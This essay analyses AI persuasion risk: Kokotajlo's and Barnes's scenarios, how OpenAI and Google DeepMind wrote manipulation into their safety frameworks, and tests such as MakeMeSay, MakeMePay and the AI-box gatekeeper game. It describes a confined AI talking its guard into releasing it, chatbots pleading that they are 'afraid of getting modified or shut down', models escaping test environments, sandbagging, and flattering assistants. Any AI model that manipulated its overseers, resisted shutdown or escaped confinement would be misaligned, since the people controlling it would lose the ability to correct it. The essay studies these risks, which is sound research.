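Goldstein and colleagues wanted to avoid concentrating only on doomsday scenarios, but Daniel Kokotajlo, whom they thanked for comments, had already connected propaganda with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. His *Persuasion Tools* (2020) has the subtitle "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do. Kokotajlo had no laboratory experiment or survey to support his argument. He began with a scenario by the writer Wei Dai in which "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane", where "memetic" refers to ideas that spread from person to person. He didn't think this was likely. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, defences to improve too, and societies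 to become somewhat worse at working out what is true.

Some of these tools already existed, such as software that tests which political messages work and feeds that select what people read. Others were chatbots and "coaches", which would advise a human persuader during a conversation. In Kokotajlo's invented example of what they might learn, a system with records of millions of conversations finds that a certain sort of person gets flustered when someone challenges their prejudice against machine consciousness. If the persuader then sympathises and changes the subject, half of these people accept an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with 10% otherwise. The system can rely on what has worked on similar people, without understanding any of them deeply. The gatekeeper claim instead requires the AI to outthink one person at the first attempt.

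In Kokotajlo's scenario for lasting harm, political and religious movements use persuasion tools to keep their members loyal and to recruit outsiders. Bigger movements have more money and data, so their tools improve faster. The world ends up with fewer, stronger ideologies whose followers rarely leave or compromise. That makes wars and revolutions more likely, and makes it harder for people to agree on what to do about dangerous technologies, including AI. Humanity could therefore lose its chance to prevent an AI catastrophe some time before any AI took control. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that this problem was even more important than AI misalignment.

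His evidence for such large effects was thin. He mentioned suggestions that printing helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped totalitarian movements, and he had the impression that public reasoning had got worse over the previous decade. But printing and radio also spread accurate knowledge, and he counted search engines and Wikipedia as improvements. The argument is more convincing for smaller effects. A coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would not look like mind control, but it could still matter a great deal if one movement had it and its rivals didn't.

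A commenter objected that nobody could use persuasion to make humanity devote itself to paperclips, a standard example of a worthless goal that an AI might pursue, because people with more attractive ideas would win. Kokotajlo agreed but described a stranger possibility in which some people build a tool that promotes paperclips, try it on themselves as a joke, and become so committed that they keep using and improving it. They do all the planning and fighting, and the AI has no goals of its own. He would still count this as an AI takeover, since an AI would be causing people to remake the world according to inhuman values. He called the example "super unrealistic" and admitted that the subtitle had been a mistake, but he expected many people to use such tools willingly to strengthen beliefs they already held.

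Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, developed the case further in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. Barnes tried to define high competence at persuasion using a hypothetical conversation. Someone talks to a charismatic AI for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie, manipulate them and show them realistic fake videos. The AI counts as highly competent if there is about a 50% chance that, for the next few days, the person would trust it more than any other source of information. This is close to the AI-box experiment, because a forewarned person changes their mind in conversation, but here the AI succeeds by getting the person to come back for advice rather than to let it out of a box.

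Barnes also defined two weaker kinds. A companion chatbot would form an emotional bond with its user over some months and influence their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner. An assistant would be so reliable on things users could check that they would trust it on things they couldn't, and let it filter their news. Barnes estimated the chance that each kind would be technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated work, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She gave the strongest kind 15% and each weaker kind 30%, and called these "very made-up numbers".

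By a rough calculation, $100 million would pay for five million hours of conversation at $20 an hour, or 30 million ten-minute chats. Developers could ask people for their opinions after each chat and use the answers to train the AI to change their minds. But Barnes recognised that what people say just after a conversation may not be what they really believe or will act on later.

From there Barnes's argument resembles Kokotajlo's, but she explained more fully why the harm might last. Ideologies currently lose followers all the time, because children don't absorb everything their parents believe and because facts contradict what they were taught. Barnes argued that persuasive AI would reduce these losses, so an ideology's success would depend less on whether it was true and more on how aggressively it spread. Parents would fear other people's AIs and expose their children only to approved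 material. Communities could stop cooperating with each other, or authoritarian governments could face almost no opposition. Beyond some point, whoever controlled the persuasive systems could also take over any attempt to check whether AI was truthful.

A company that trains its assistant on customers' approval may end up, without anyone planning it, with one that tells customers what they want to hear and reinforces their existing mistakes.

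Barnes took seriously the evidence that people are hard to manipulate. Humans have long had reasons both to manipulate one another and to resist it, so evolution probably hasn't left an easy way for strangers to control us. The CIA's MKUltra programme had looked for one without much success. Political canvassing seemed to do little, studies of propaganda found effects of perhaps one or two percentage points of the vote, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Barnes answered that friends and spouses probably influence people far more than advertisements do, and that AI could give everybody that kind of personal attention, which is otherwise scarce. This is plausible, but it depends on the effects of relationships that last for months, and Barnes acknowledged that good data on these were hard to get.

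Kokotajlo liked her analysis but thought it relied too much on exotic chatbots. In his more ordinary scenario, by 2026 one censor with AI assistants does the work of hundreds or thousands, and propaganda is twice as effective as it was in 2020. He considered that world very dangerous even if nobody fell in love with a chatbot.

### What happened to the AI's own goal

Both writers still referred to the AI-box experiment. Kokotajlo recommended a report of one of the later games. Barnes cited the games when estimating how persuasive humans can be, which she took as a minimum for what AI might achieve, though she warned that the same techniques might not work outside the game. Neither writer dropped the older worry. Barnes thought the threat from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as that from misaligned AI, and that once an AI could plan strategically better than humans, manipulation would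 be just one of its ways to gain power.

The imprisoned AI's plea for mercy carried over to the worry about mass persuasion. In one of Barnes's scenarios, companies facing unwelcome regulation use their companion chatbots to make users feel sorry for an AI that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down". pinkgothic won a game with a similar appeal, and Feynman imagined a similar crowd. In Barnes's scenario, though, the companies want the result, and the chatbots may have no goals of their own. Kokotajlo suspected that chatbots would start talking this way without instructions. He asked GPT-3 five times what it thought of such regulation. Two answers supported it, two opposed it and one was confused, so the model was not pursuing a plan to stay switched on.

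In the older scenario, the AI's wish to get out explained why it would manipulate anyone and why its helpfulness might be part of the manipulation. Once a propagandist, a company or a believer supplies the motive, the worry can apply to a model as weak as GPT-2, and governments can respond by going after the people who misuse it. But researchers who look only for bad users may not ask whether a model is manipulating an honest user. Barnes's example of the flattering assistant shows that such manipulation could happen even if the model has no secret goal.

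On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a forecast that combined parts of both worries. In a social media post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he said he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Lee (2023) reported the post for Fox News as a warning, in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. In the gatekeeper claim, an AI is superhumanly persuasive because it is a superintelligence. If persuasion came first, as Altman expected, companies might be selling such an AI to the public before anyone saw a reason to confine it.

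The post gave no evidence and did not specify who would be persuading whom. A later Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, also covered whether AI could change someone's mind by accident. Altman's post did not define "superhuman" either. It could mean that an AI moves the average voter slightly further than the best human campaigner can, or that it persuades a determined person whom no human could persuade, as the gatekeeper claim requires.

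## How did AI companies write manipulation into their risk thresholds?

Five months before Altman's post, 21 researchers had proposed that companies test their models for manipulation before releasing them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities that developers should look for, including cyberattacks, weapons acquisition, and persuasion and manipulation. The group included staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, where Kokotajlo, another member, had moved. They thanked Barnes and Brundage for comments.

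Shevlane and colleagues describe a persuasive model as one that can shape people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and promote a chosen story in conversation or on social media. It can also convince people to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, "including unethical acts". A confined AI would need that last ability to persuade someone to release it. But the paper lists escape separately, under self-proliferation, and mentions corrupting an engineer and exploiting a software flaw as possible methods.

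They advised developers to assume, when judging a model's abilities, that someone would misuse it or that it would turn out to have harmful aims of its own. Developers then don't have to decide who would want the manipulation, so the same test can apply to both worries.

Their definition of an extreme risk could also cover harm to public debate. A risk was extreme if it could kill tens of thousands of people, do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or badly disrupt the social and political order, such as through a significant decline in the quality of public discourse. But they left out risks that depend especially heavily on wider social and political forces, because tests of a model reveal less about those. This makes mass persuasion hard to place, since the harm a persuasive model does to public debate depends a great deal on the country's media, its elections and who else has such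 a model.

Google DeepMind was already working on a test of manipulation, a game called "Make-me-say". The model has to get a person to say a particular word without the person knowing that this is its aim. Like the AI-box experiment, the game has one listener and a yes-or-no result, but here the listener has no reason to avoid saying the word.

### OpenAI's four levels

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made persuasion one of four formal risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, both with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could not continue developing one still rated critical with safeguards.

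OpenAI defined a model's persuasive ability by the kinds of persuasive content it would make inexpensive to produce. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human work, such as holding a long personal conversation or making a polished podcast. But a model could produce any persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
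|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would be like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or fraud |
| High | Persuade about as well as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
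| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It could help someone control nation-states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

The medium level follows the reasoning of the 2018 report on malicious use, that AI mattered because it replaced skilled labour. The high level is harder to interpret. OpenAI didn't define a "country-wide change agent", but presumably meant someone like a politician or the leader of a movement. Such people build their influence over years, with followers, money and luck, so it is hard to see how a tester could compare a chatbot with them. OpenAI acknowledged that its medium and higher thresholds were speculative.

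OpenAI's critical level for persuasion covers models that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, an ability the company called superhuman. Such a model could presumably convince most people to let it out of a box, so the critical level is probably the closest a major AI company has come to writing the gatekeeper claim into a rule.

But the definition leaves out the gatekeeper's resolve to resist. People who fall for a fraud act against their interests, usually because they don't realise what is happening. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper has thought about the danger beforehand and would have to release the AI knowingly. A model might manipulate nearly everyone in ordinary life and still fail with somebody who was expecting it to try.

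In another respect, OpenAI's critical threshold required more than the gatekeeper claim does, because a confined AI only has to persuade whoever is at the terminal. A model that could persuade one guard in five would fall far below the threshold, but if five guards took turns and each decided independently, it would have about a two-in-three chance of getting out.

OpenAI also seems to have had human users of the model in mind, since it described critical persuasion as a weapon. It covered a model's own escape under a separate category, model autonomy, whose critical level included a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's systems despite current security. OpenAI expected its categories to interact, and it counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information) as part of persuasion, but it did not describe a model persuading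 people to let it out.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework but thought OpenAI had set the critical thresholds too high. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he warned that "if you get this wrong all could be lost". Persuasion adds a difficulty, because testing whether a model reaches the critical threshold means letting it talk to people, who are then in much the same position as a gatekeeper.

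### OpenAI removes persuasion

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that these were the first changes since December 2023. The new version does not include persuasion in either its three "tracked categories" or its five "research categories". The tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these before release and prepares safeguards for them. It studies the research categories because they might cause or contribute to severe harm later. One of these is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than in real use.

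To become a tracked category, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, with an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm. It must be measurable, so that tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm. It must be severe. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021. Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it immediately or there is no feasible way to put it right.

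OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It cited this definition when it wrote that the risks of persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not address each of the five criteria.

OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, a published set of rules for how its models should behave, which prohibited using its products to manipulate political views. It also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models were and how they affected users' emotional well-being. Its summary of the changes added that it restricted political campaigning and lobbying with its tools and investigated misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI thought many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, and gave as examples its work with C2PA, an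 industry group that develops ways to record where digital media came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject in Florida and California.

These measures deal with some kinds of persuasion much better than others. A record of origin helps someone who might mistake a generated photograph for a real one, but it does little for a person arguing with a chatbot, who already knows that an AI is writing the replies. Monitoring would work better against a propagandist who needs weeks and many messages to have any effect than against a model at the old critical level, which might need only one conversation.

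OpenAI's appeal to severe harm is also puzzling, because its 2023 definition was very similar. It covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". Neither version mentions damage to democracy, which Shevlane and colleagues would have counted under their third kind of extreme risk. A foreign government's use of a model to swing an election would qualify only if it eventually led to enough deaths or economic losses. That was already true when OpenAI first included persuasion, so changing "many" to "thousands" doesn't seem enough to explain why OpenAI removed it.

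OpenAI's other criteria don't settle the matter either. Cheap, personalized mass persuasion plausibly counts as new, since OpenAI let a risk qualify on cost or scale alone. Researchers can partly measure it, though a shift on a rating scale may not closely track political damage. Mass persuasion isn't instantaneous, and people disagree most about whether a society could repair the harm afterwards. The answer is probably different for a slightly misinformed public than for one that a government has kept loyal with persuasive AI.

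The gatekeeper claim is almost the opposite case. If a superintelligence talked its way out and turned on humanity, the harm would be severe, new and possibly irreversible. But nobody can yet test a superintelligence, so a company that tracks only measurable dangers would leave the gatekeeper claim out.

This somewhat supports the idea that testability moved attention away from the gatekeeper. But testability can't be the whole reason for OpenAI's decision, because the company created its research categories partly for capabilities it couldn't yet measure rigorously, and it could have put persuasion there.

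### The dispute over the removal

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for *Fortune* in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the decision was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, though he offered no evidence about its motives.

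Radsch points to a real gap, but OpenAI had deliberately limited the framework to very large harms. A chatbot that manipulated one child would fall outside it, even if the result was terrible. OpenAI could reasonably deal with such cases under other rules, as long as those rules were as demanding as the ones it applied before releasing a model.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be getting closer to posing them. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral. Krishna thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or as something its existing usage rules cover, and that it remained to be seen how this would work in politics.

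The best defence came from an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical attack. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mentioned research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But OpenAI's remaining categories can also do both good and harm. OpenAI says biological capabilities could lead to new cures as well as weapons, and it still sets thresholds for them, so the difficulty of testing is the stronger part of the defence.

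Mowshowitz had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the 2023 framework, and noted that other companies' similar frameworks lacked it. In his *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he agreed that society should handle the milder risks. But he didn't think society could cope with an AI that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, and he wanted OpenAI to track the capability long before it became dangerous. He also asked o3, a model that OpenAI released just after the revised framework, to assess the company's argument. It recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

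He mainly objected to the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which he traced to Meta (OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly inspired its criteria). He thought it made sense to exclude harms that people can correct once they appear. But persuasion might be different, because the people who would have to correct it could be persuaded not to. A model at the critical level could presumably also convince its users that it was below that level.

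Barnes had made a similar argument in 2021, when she warned that persuasive systems might take over any attempt to check whether AI was truthful. This is a good argument about very strong persuasion, and it shows that a slow harm can still become permanent. It is much weaker for a model that shifts a vote by about one percentage point, because most people could still notice the problem and vote to address it. Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of treating persuasion as "mundane and reversible". That was probably a fair description of the risk from the models of April 2025, but OpenAI wrote the revised framework for more capable future models.

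### Google DeepMind adds a threshold

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse its manipulative abilities to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with the model, and if those changes would be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

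Google DeepMind's wording is broader than OpenAI's critical level in one way, since the model doesn't have to succeed with nearly everyone. It could meet the threshold by changing what a minority of people do, if enough people used it and the decisions were important. The wording is also further from the gatekeeper claim, because one guard's decision to open a door is not a systematic change in behaviour. Google DeepMind also classified the threshold under misuse, whereas an AI that manipulated its guard for its own purposes would belong under misalignment.

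The company called the threshold exploratory. It had not settled how to measure the capability, although its researchers later ran nine studies of manipulation with human participants. The words "substantially" and "high-stakes" also leave the company a lot of room for judgement. In version 3.1, from April 2026, the threshold is still in the misuse section and still exploratory.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both thought that researchers understood persuasion less well than cyberattacks or biological weapons, and both reserved their strictest rules for severe harm. But Google DeepMind decided to set a provisional threshold and improve the tests, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and relied mostly on rules for users and monitoring after release.

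Google DeepMind's choice at least gives outsiders something to hold the company to. But a vague threshold can look like more protection than it provides. If nobody can say in advance what result would cross it, the company can keep testing indefinitely without having to act.

### Which frameworks include persuasion now?

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published rules in May 2026, in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which it defines as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including through influence operations and election interference. OpenAI (2026) said this document explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

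OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation, because it considers the area too new and its own approach "exploratory". It also repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The lack of tiers is odd, because OpenAI had published four levels of persuasive ability in 2023. Those levels were rough, but OpenAI could have revised them, as it did with its levels for cybersecurity.

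The document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to at least about $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Mass persuasion still fits this definition poorly because its effects are spread across many people and months. OpenAI seems to have included manipulation because the law required it to, not because it had changed its mind about the Preparedness Framework.

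Anthropic, Meta and xAI had no threshold for persuasion in the frameworks they published between October 2024 and August 2025. In October 2024, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but thought the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Meta's February 2025 framework dealt with cybersecurity and with chemical and biological weapons. xAI's August 2025 framework also covered loss of control, and limited how often a model could lie in a test of honesty. Lying differs from persuasion, because a model can lie constantly without convincing anyone.

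Of these frameworks, only OpenAI's had a threshold for manipulation in early 2025, and only Google DeepMind's had one that autumn. Anthropic and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, which commits them to assess harmful manipulation whether or not their own frameworks mention it. Meta declined to sign.

OpenAI is changing its framework again, for reasons that have more to do with the old worry about confining AI than with manipulation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that models from several laboratories had escaped their test environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stronger isolation, more monitoring and a two-week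 pause in some of the company's training. In it, the company promised to update the Preparedness Framework but did not mention persuasion.

In September OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called it the first model to receive that rating in any category. Under the 2023 framework, the company would also have had to rate Astra's ability to persuade. Companies are again thinking about how to keep a model confined, but they mostly expect it to escape by finding a software flaw.

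If OpenAI restored persuasion, it would have to choose a test, and the choice could decide the result. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared eight ways of measuring how persuasive models are and found that they fell roughly into two groups, one for rational persuasion and one for manipulation. This grouping is tentative because there were so few tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation.

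A model may also score low on manipulation because it refuses to manipulate, not because it can't. One of the tests asked models to argue for a false claim. When the researchers counted only the attempts in which the models complied, the ranking followed the models' general capability and matched the ranking from the tests of rational persuasion. This matters for a threshold because someone who wants to misuse a model will try to get around its refusals. OpenAI allows for this in its tracked categories by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, but it has no such rule for persuasion.

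## Can the claim about a gatekeeper be tested on current models?

Nobody can test the gatekeeper claim directly, because that would take a superintelligence. This is the best argument that researchers turned to mass persuasion because it was the problem they could test. But companies test for many dangers they can't reproduce, usually by measuring something smaller, and a smaller version of Yudkowsky's game isn't hard to design.

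### Three obstacles

Testing the claim on a current model means extrapolating to a stronger mind that doesn't exist yet, and nobody knows how much more persuasive that mind would be. In chess, a stronger program can beat players who held out against weaker ones. In noughts and crosses it can't, because a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. Yudkowsky thinks persuading a determined gatekeeper is like chess. People who say the gatekeeper can just keep typing "No" think it is like noughts and crosses. Tests on a series of increasingly strong models might suggest who is right, but a test on one model can't.

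Part of the gatekeeper claim is that some series of messages would get a given gatekeeper to open the door, and that a superintelligence could find it. Tests with current models therefore have the same limitation as Yudkowsky's tests with human players. A model's success would support the claim, but its failure would be only weak evidence against it.

A realistic test also needs real stakes, which research ethics rules out. Akbulut and colleagues refused to cause real harm, based on principles that a US commission set out in 1979. Their participants thought they could lose at most a small bonus.

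Researchers could tell participants that a harmless chatbot was dangerous. But anyone who believed this and let it out would think, until the debriefing, that they had done something terrible, which is itself a harm. Anyone who didn't believe the story would treat the test as a game. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly says that safe tests of dangerous capabilities can't perfectly reproduce real crises, so testers should publish the limits of their results. It adds that testers shouldn't try to reproduce crises perfectly, given that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

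Better models won't solve this last problem, because a fully realistic test of a superintelligence would also be a way of letting it out.

### How many games would it take?

The AI player won three of Yudkowsky's five games, or 60%. If every game had the same underlying chance of a release, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of chances that fit the result, runs from about 15% to 95%. At a true rate of 14.7%, the AI player would win three or more of the five games only 2.5% of the time, and at 94.7%, three or fewer wins would be equally rare. So we can't tell from these games whether gatekeepers usually hold out or nearly always give in.

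Even this range is probably too narrow, because the first two gatekeepers and the later three may have had different chances of giving in. Both of the first two gave in, which fits any rate from 16% to 100%, and one of the later three did, which fits any rate from 1% to 91%. The calculation also assumes that the number of games was fixed in advance, but Yudkowsky stopped because he had started to lose.

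Suppose a persuader fails in all *n* attempts. If its true chance of success is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that still fits the result is the one that makes that chance 5%. For a large *n*, this value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 30 refusals in a row, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%, and a tester would need 300 refusals to bring the limit down to 1%.

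Even a 1% chance of release in each conversation would add up over many conversations. If each attempt were independent, a confined AI would have about a 95% chance of getting out at least once in 300 conversations. A laboratory whose staff talked to it once a day would reach that number in under a year.

The limit also applies only to the persuader, gatekeepers and amount of time used in the test. Three hundred refusals to one model are weak evidence that people would refuse its successor, so a tester would have to repeat the test for every new model. Doing so with human gatekeepers is slow and expensive, so it is tempting to replace them with a second AI model.

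### Games between two models

In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues paid participants to talk to the company's Gemini 1.0 models. In some dialogues the model tried to get them to donate some of their bonus to charity. In others it had a hidden aim, such as getting them to click on a suspicious link. The team found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. Clicking on a link is an action, which makes it closer to the gatekeeper's decision than a survey answer would be. But unlike the gatekeeper, the participants hadn't resolved beforehand to refuse.

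OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for a model released that February, describes two games in which one language model tries to manipulate another model instead of a person.

In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays the "mark", who has just received an imaginary $100 and has instructions to use it rationally. GPT-4.5 played the con artist in 1,000 games against an older model, GPT-4o, and got some money in 57% of them, the highest rate of any model tested, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. But its strategy was to ask for very little ("Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely"). Deep research, an OpenAI system for long research tasks, got money less often but took the largest share of the money on offer, 21%. A gatekeeper's choice is all or nothing, so to test the gatekeeper claim, the game would have to count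 only the marks who gave away all their money.

In MakeMeSay, the manipulator has to get an unsuspecting target to say a codeword, such as "crate", without saying it first. The manipulator loses if the target can guess the codeword after being told there was one. Google DeepMind was developing a similar game with the same goal in 2023. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games and deep research won 24%. *MakeMeSay*, the documentation for a later open-source version, cites earlier OpenAI results of 30% for GPT-4o and 40% for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, from 1,600 games.

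MakeMeSay is nearly the reverse of the AI-box experiment. Yudkowsky counted a release only if the gatekeeper knowingly let the AI out. In MakeMeSay, the manipulator wins only if the target doesn't realise what it has done. A high score therefore shows skill at steering someone who isn't on guard, which would help a fraudster but may not help an AI whose gatekeeper expects a trick.

The scores didn't rise steadily with general ability either. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 and deep research on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, yet it had the highest success rate in both games. If persuasion doesn't improve along with other skills, it is harder to extrapolate from current models to a superintelligence. The simpler explanation may be that these games measure persuasion badly. GPT-4o is also an odd substitute for a person, since its developers trained it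 to help whoever is talking to it.

In the same document, OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach, because real-world persuasion also depends on how someone personalises content, distributes it at scale and presents it over time. Distribution and repetition matter much more to a propaganda campaign than to an AI trying to persuade one guard in one evening. OpenAI was worried that its tests didn't resemble mass persuasion closely enough, but apparently not that they lacked a target who was trying to resist. Less than two months later, it removed persuasion from its framework and, as Axios reported, stopped testing its models specifically for persuasion.

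xAI still used one of the games in April 2026. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model won 8% of its MakeMeSay games against a smaller model, Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for its predecessor, Grok 4. xAI called the test "particularly simple" and concluded that a model that did so poorly on it didn't pose significant risks through advanced persuasion. That conclusion is too quick, because a low score may understate what a model can do. OpenAI had warned that its own scores were probably lower bounds, since better prompting could bring out more ability. A model might also be bad at getting someone to say a codeword but good at other kinds of persuasion. By August, the contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) no longer included any test of manipulation.

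The game MakeMeSay seems to have stayed in use partly because it was already available. TakeoverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation*, a page that tracks models' scores, says the site chose the game primarily because OpenAI had adopted it. The page had gone 13 months without a new result, and it asked scientists to test new models on people regularly and ethically.

One of the two games, *Make Me Pay*, has something like a gatekeeper. The documentation for an open-source version that runs on the UK AI Security Institute's testing software describes a "guarded" setting, in which the mark faces a single persuader. The instructions warn the mark that the other side will try to deceive it and forbid it to give money away for any reason. The documentation gives no scores for this setting. The software runs only 20 games by default, so even if the mark never paid, the persuader's true success rate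 could still be as high as about 14%. More games would be easy to run, but they would still measure how reliably a language model follows an instruction under pressure, and a person's resolve may fail for different reasons.

Testers can also avoid the ethical problem by counting attempts instead of successes. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from FAR.AI, took this approach and found that many leading models would argue for dangerous things even when nobody tried to bypass their safeguards. This is useful for assessing a product, but a gatekeeper's safety depends on whether the attempts succeed.

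### People who knew what the chatbot wanted

Human participants had some of a gatekeeper's knowledge in two papers from August and September 2026. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group that saw no label. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no real difference in a second group, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Support rose by 6.3 points in a third group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its purpose.

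People in the third group knew more about the chatbot's intentions than most gatekeepers could hope to know about a superintelligence's. They reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they still moved about half as far as people who had seen nothing. (The experiment used issues on which earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade, so the average over all political questions might be lower.)

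*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports that a vaguer warning reduced persuasion by almost the same proportion. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a chatbot that usually argued against their view. Some first read a short notice saying that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in their views by about 48%, with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. Telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference.

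Both results count against the idea that knowing someone is trying to persuade you is enough to stop it from working. They are much weaker evidence about a person who has resolved to refuse. Nobody asked these participants to hold their position, they lost nothing by changing their minds, and the conversations could end after two or three exchanges. Some of the remaining change may also have been reasonable, because a person can know that an advocate is one-sided and still learn from the advocate's facts. Half the usual shift in opinion also doesn't imply half the usual chance of releasing the AI. A gatekeeper might move from 5 to 11 on a scale of willingness to release it and still refuse.

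A shopping experiment comes closer to a yes-or-no decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4% when they used ordinary search. Another version explicitly warned shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products and included "Sponsored" labels. The paper suggests that people may have noticed the labels without recognising the chatbot's arguments as a sales pitch. A gatekeeper could make a similar mistake by watching for the AI to ask for its release while accepting its helpful advice about something else.

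### The case for a weaker test

A laboratory could combine the useful parts of these experiments now, with a current model playing the AI. It could recruit people who know something about AI risk and have them explain publicly why they intend to refuse to let the AI out, as Hal Finney proposed in 2002. It could give each of them $100 to keep if the AI is still confined after two hours, and publish every conversation. At the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, 300 games would cost $12,000 in pay and at most another $30,000 in prizes. The test would be fairly weak because participants would risk only a prize, but the stakes would be higher than the $10 and $20 in Yudkowsky's first two games, which people have argued about for more than two decades.

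Replacing Yudkowsky with a model wouldn't obviously weaken the persuader either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, although its participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A model can also play hundreds of games, and losing wouldn't upset it the way it upset Yudkowsky.

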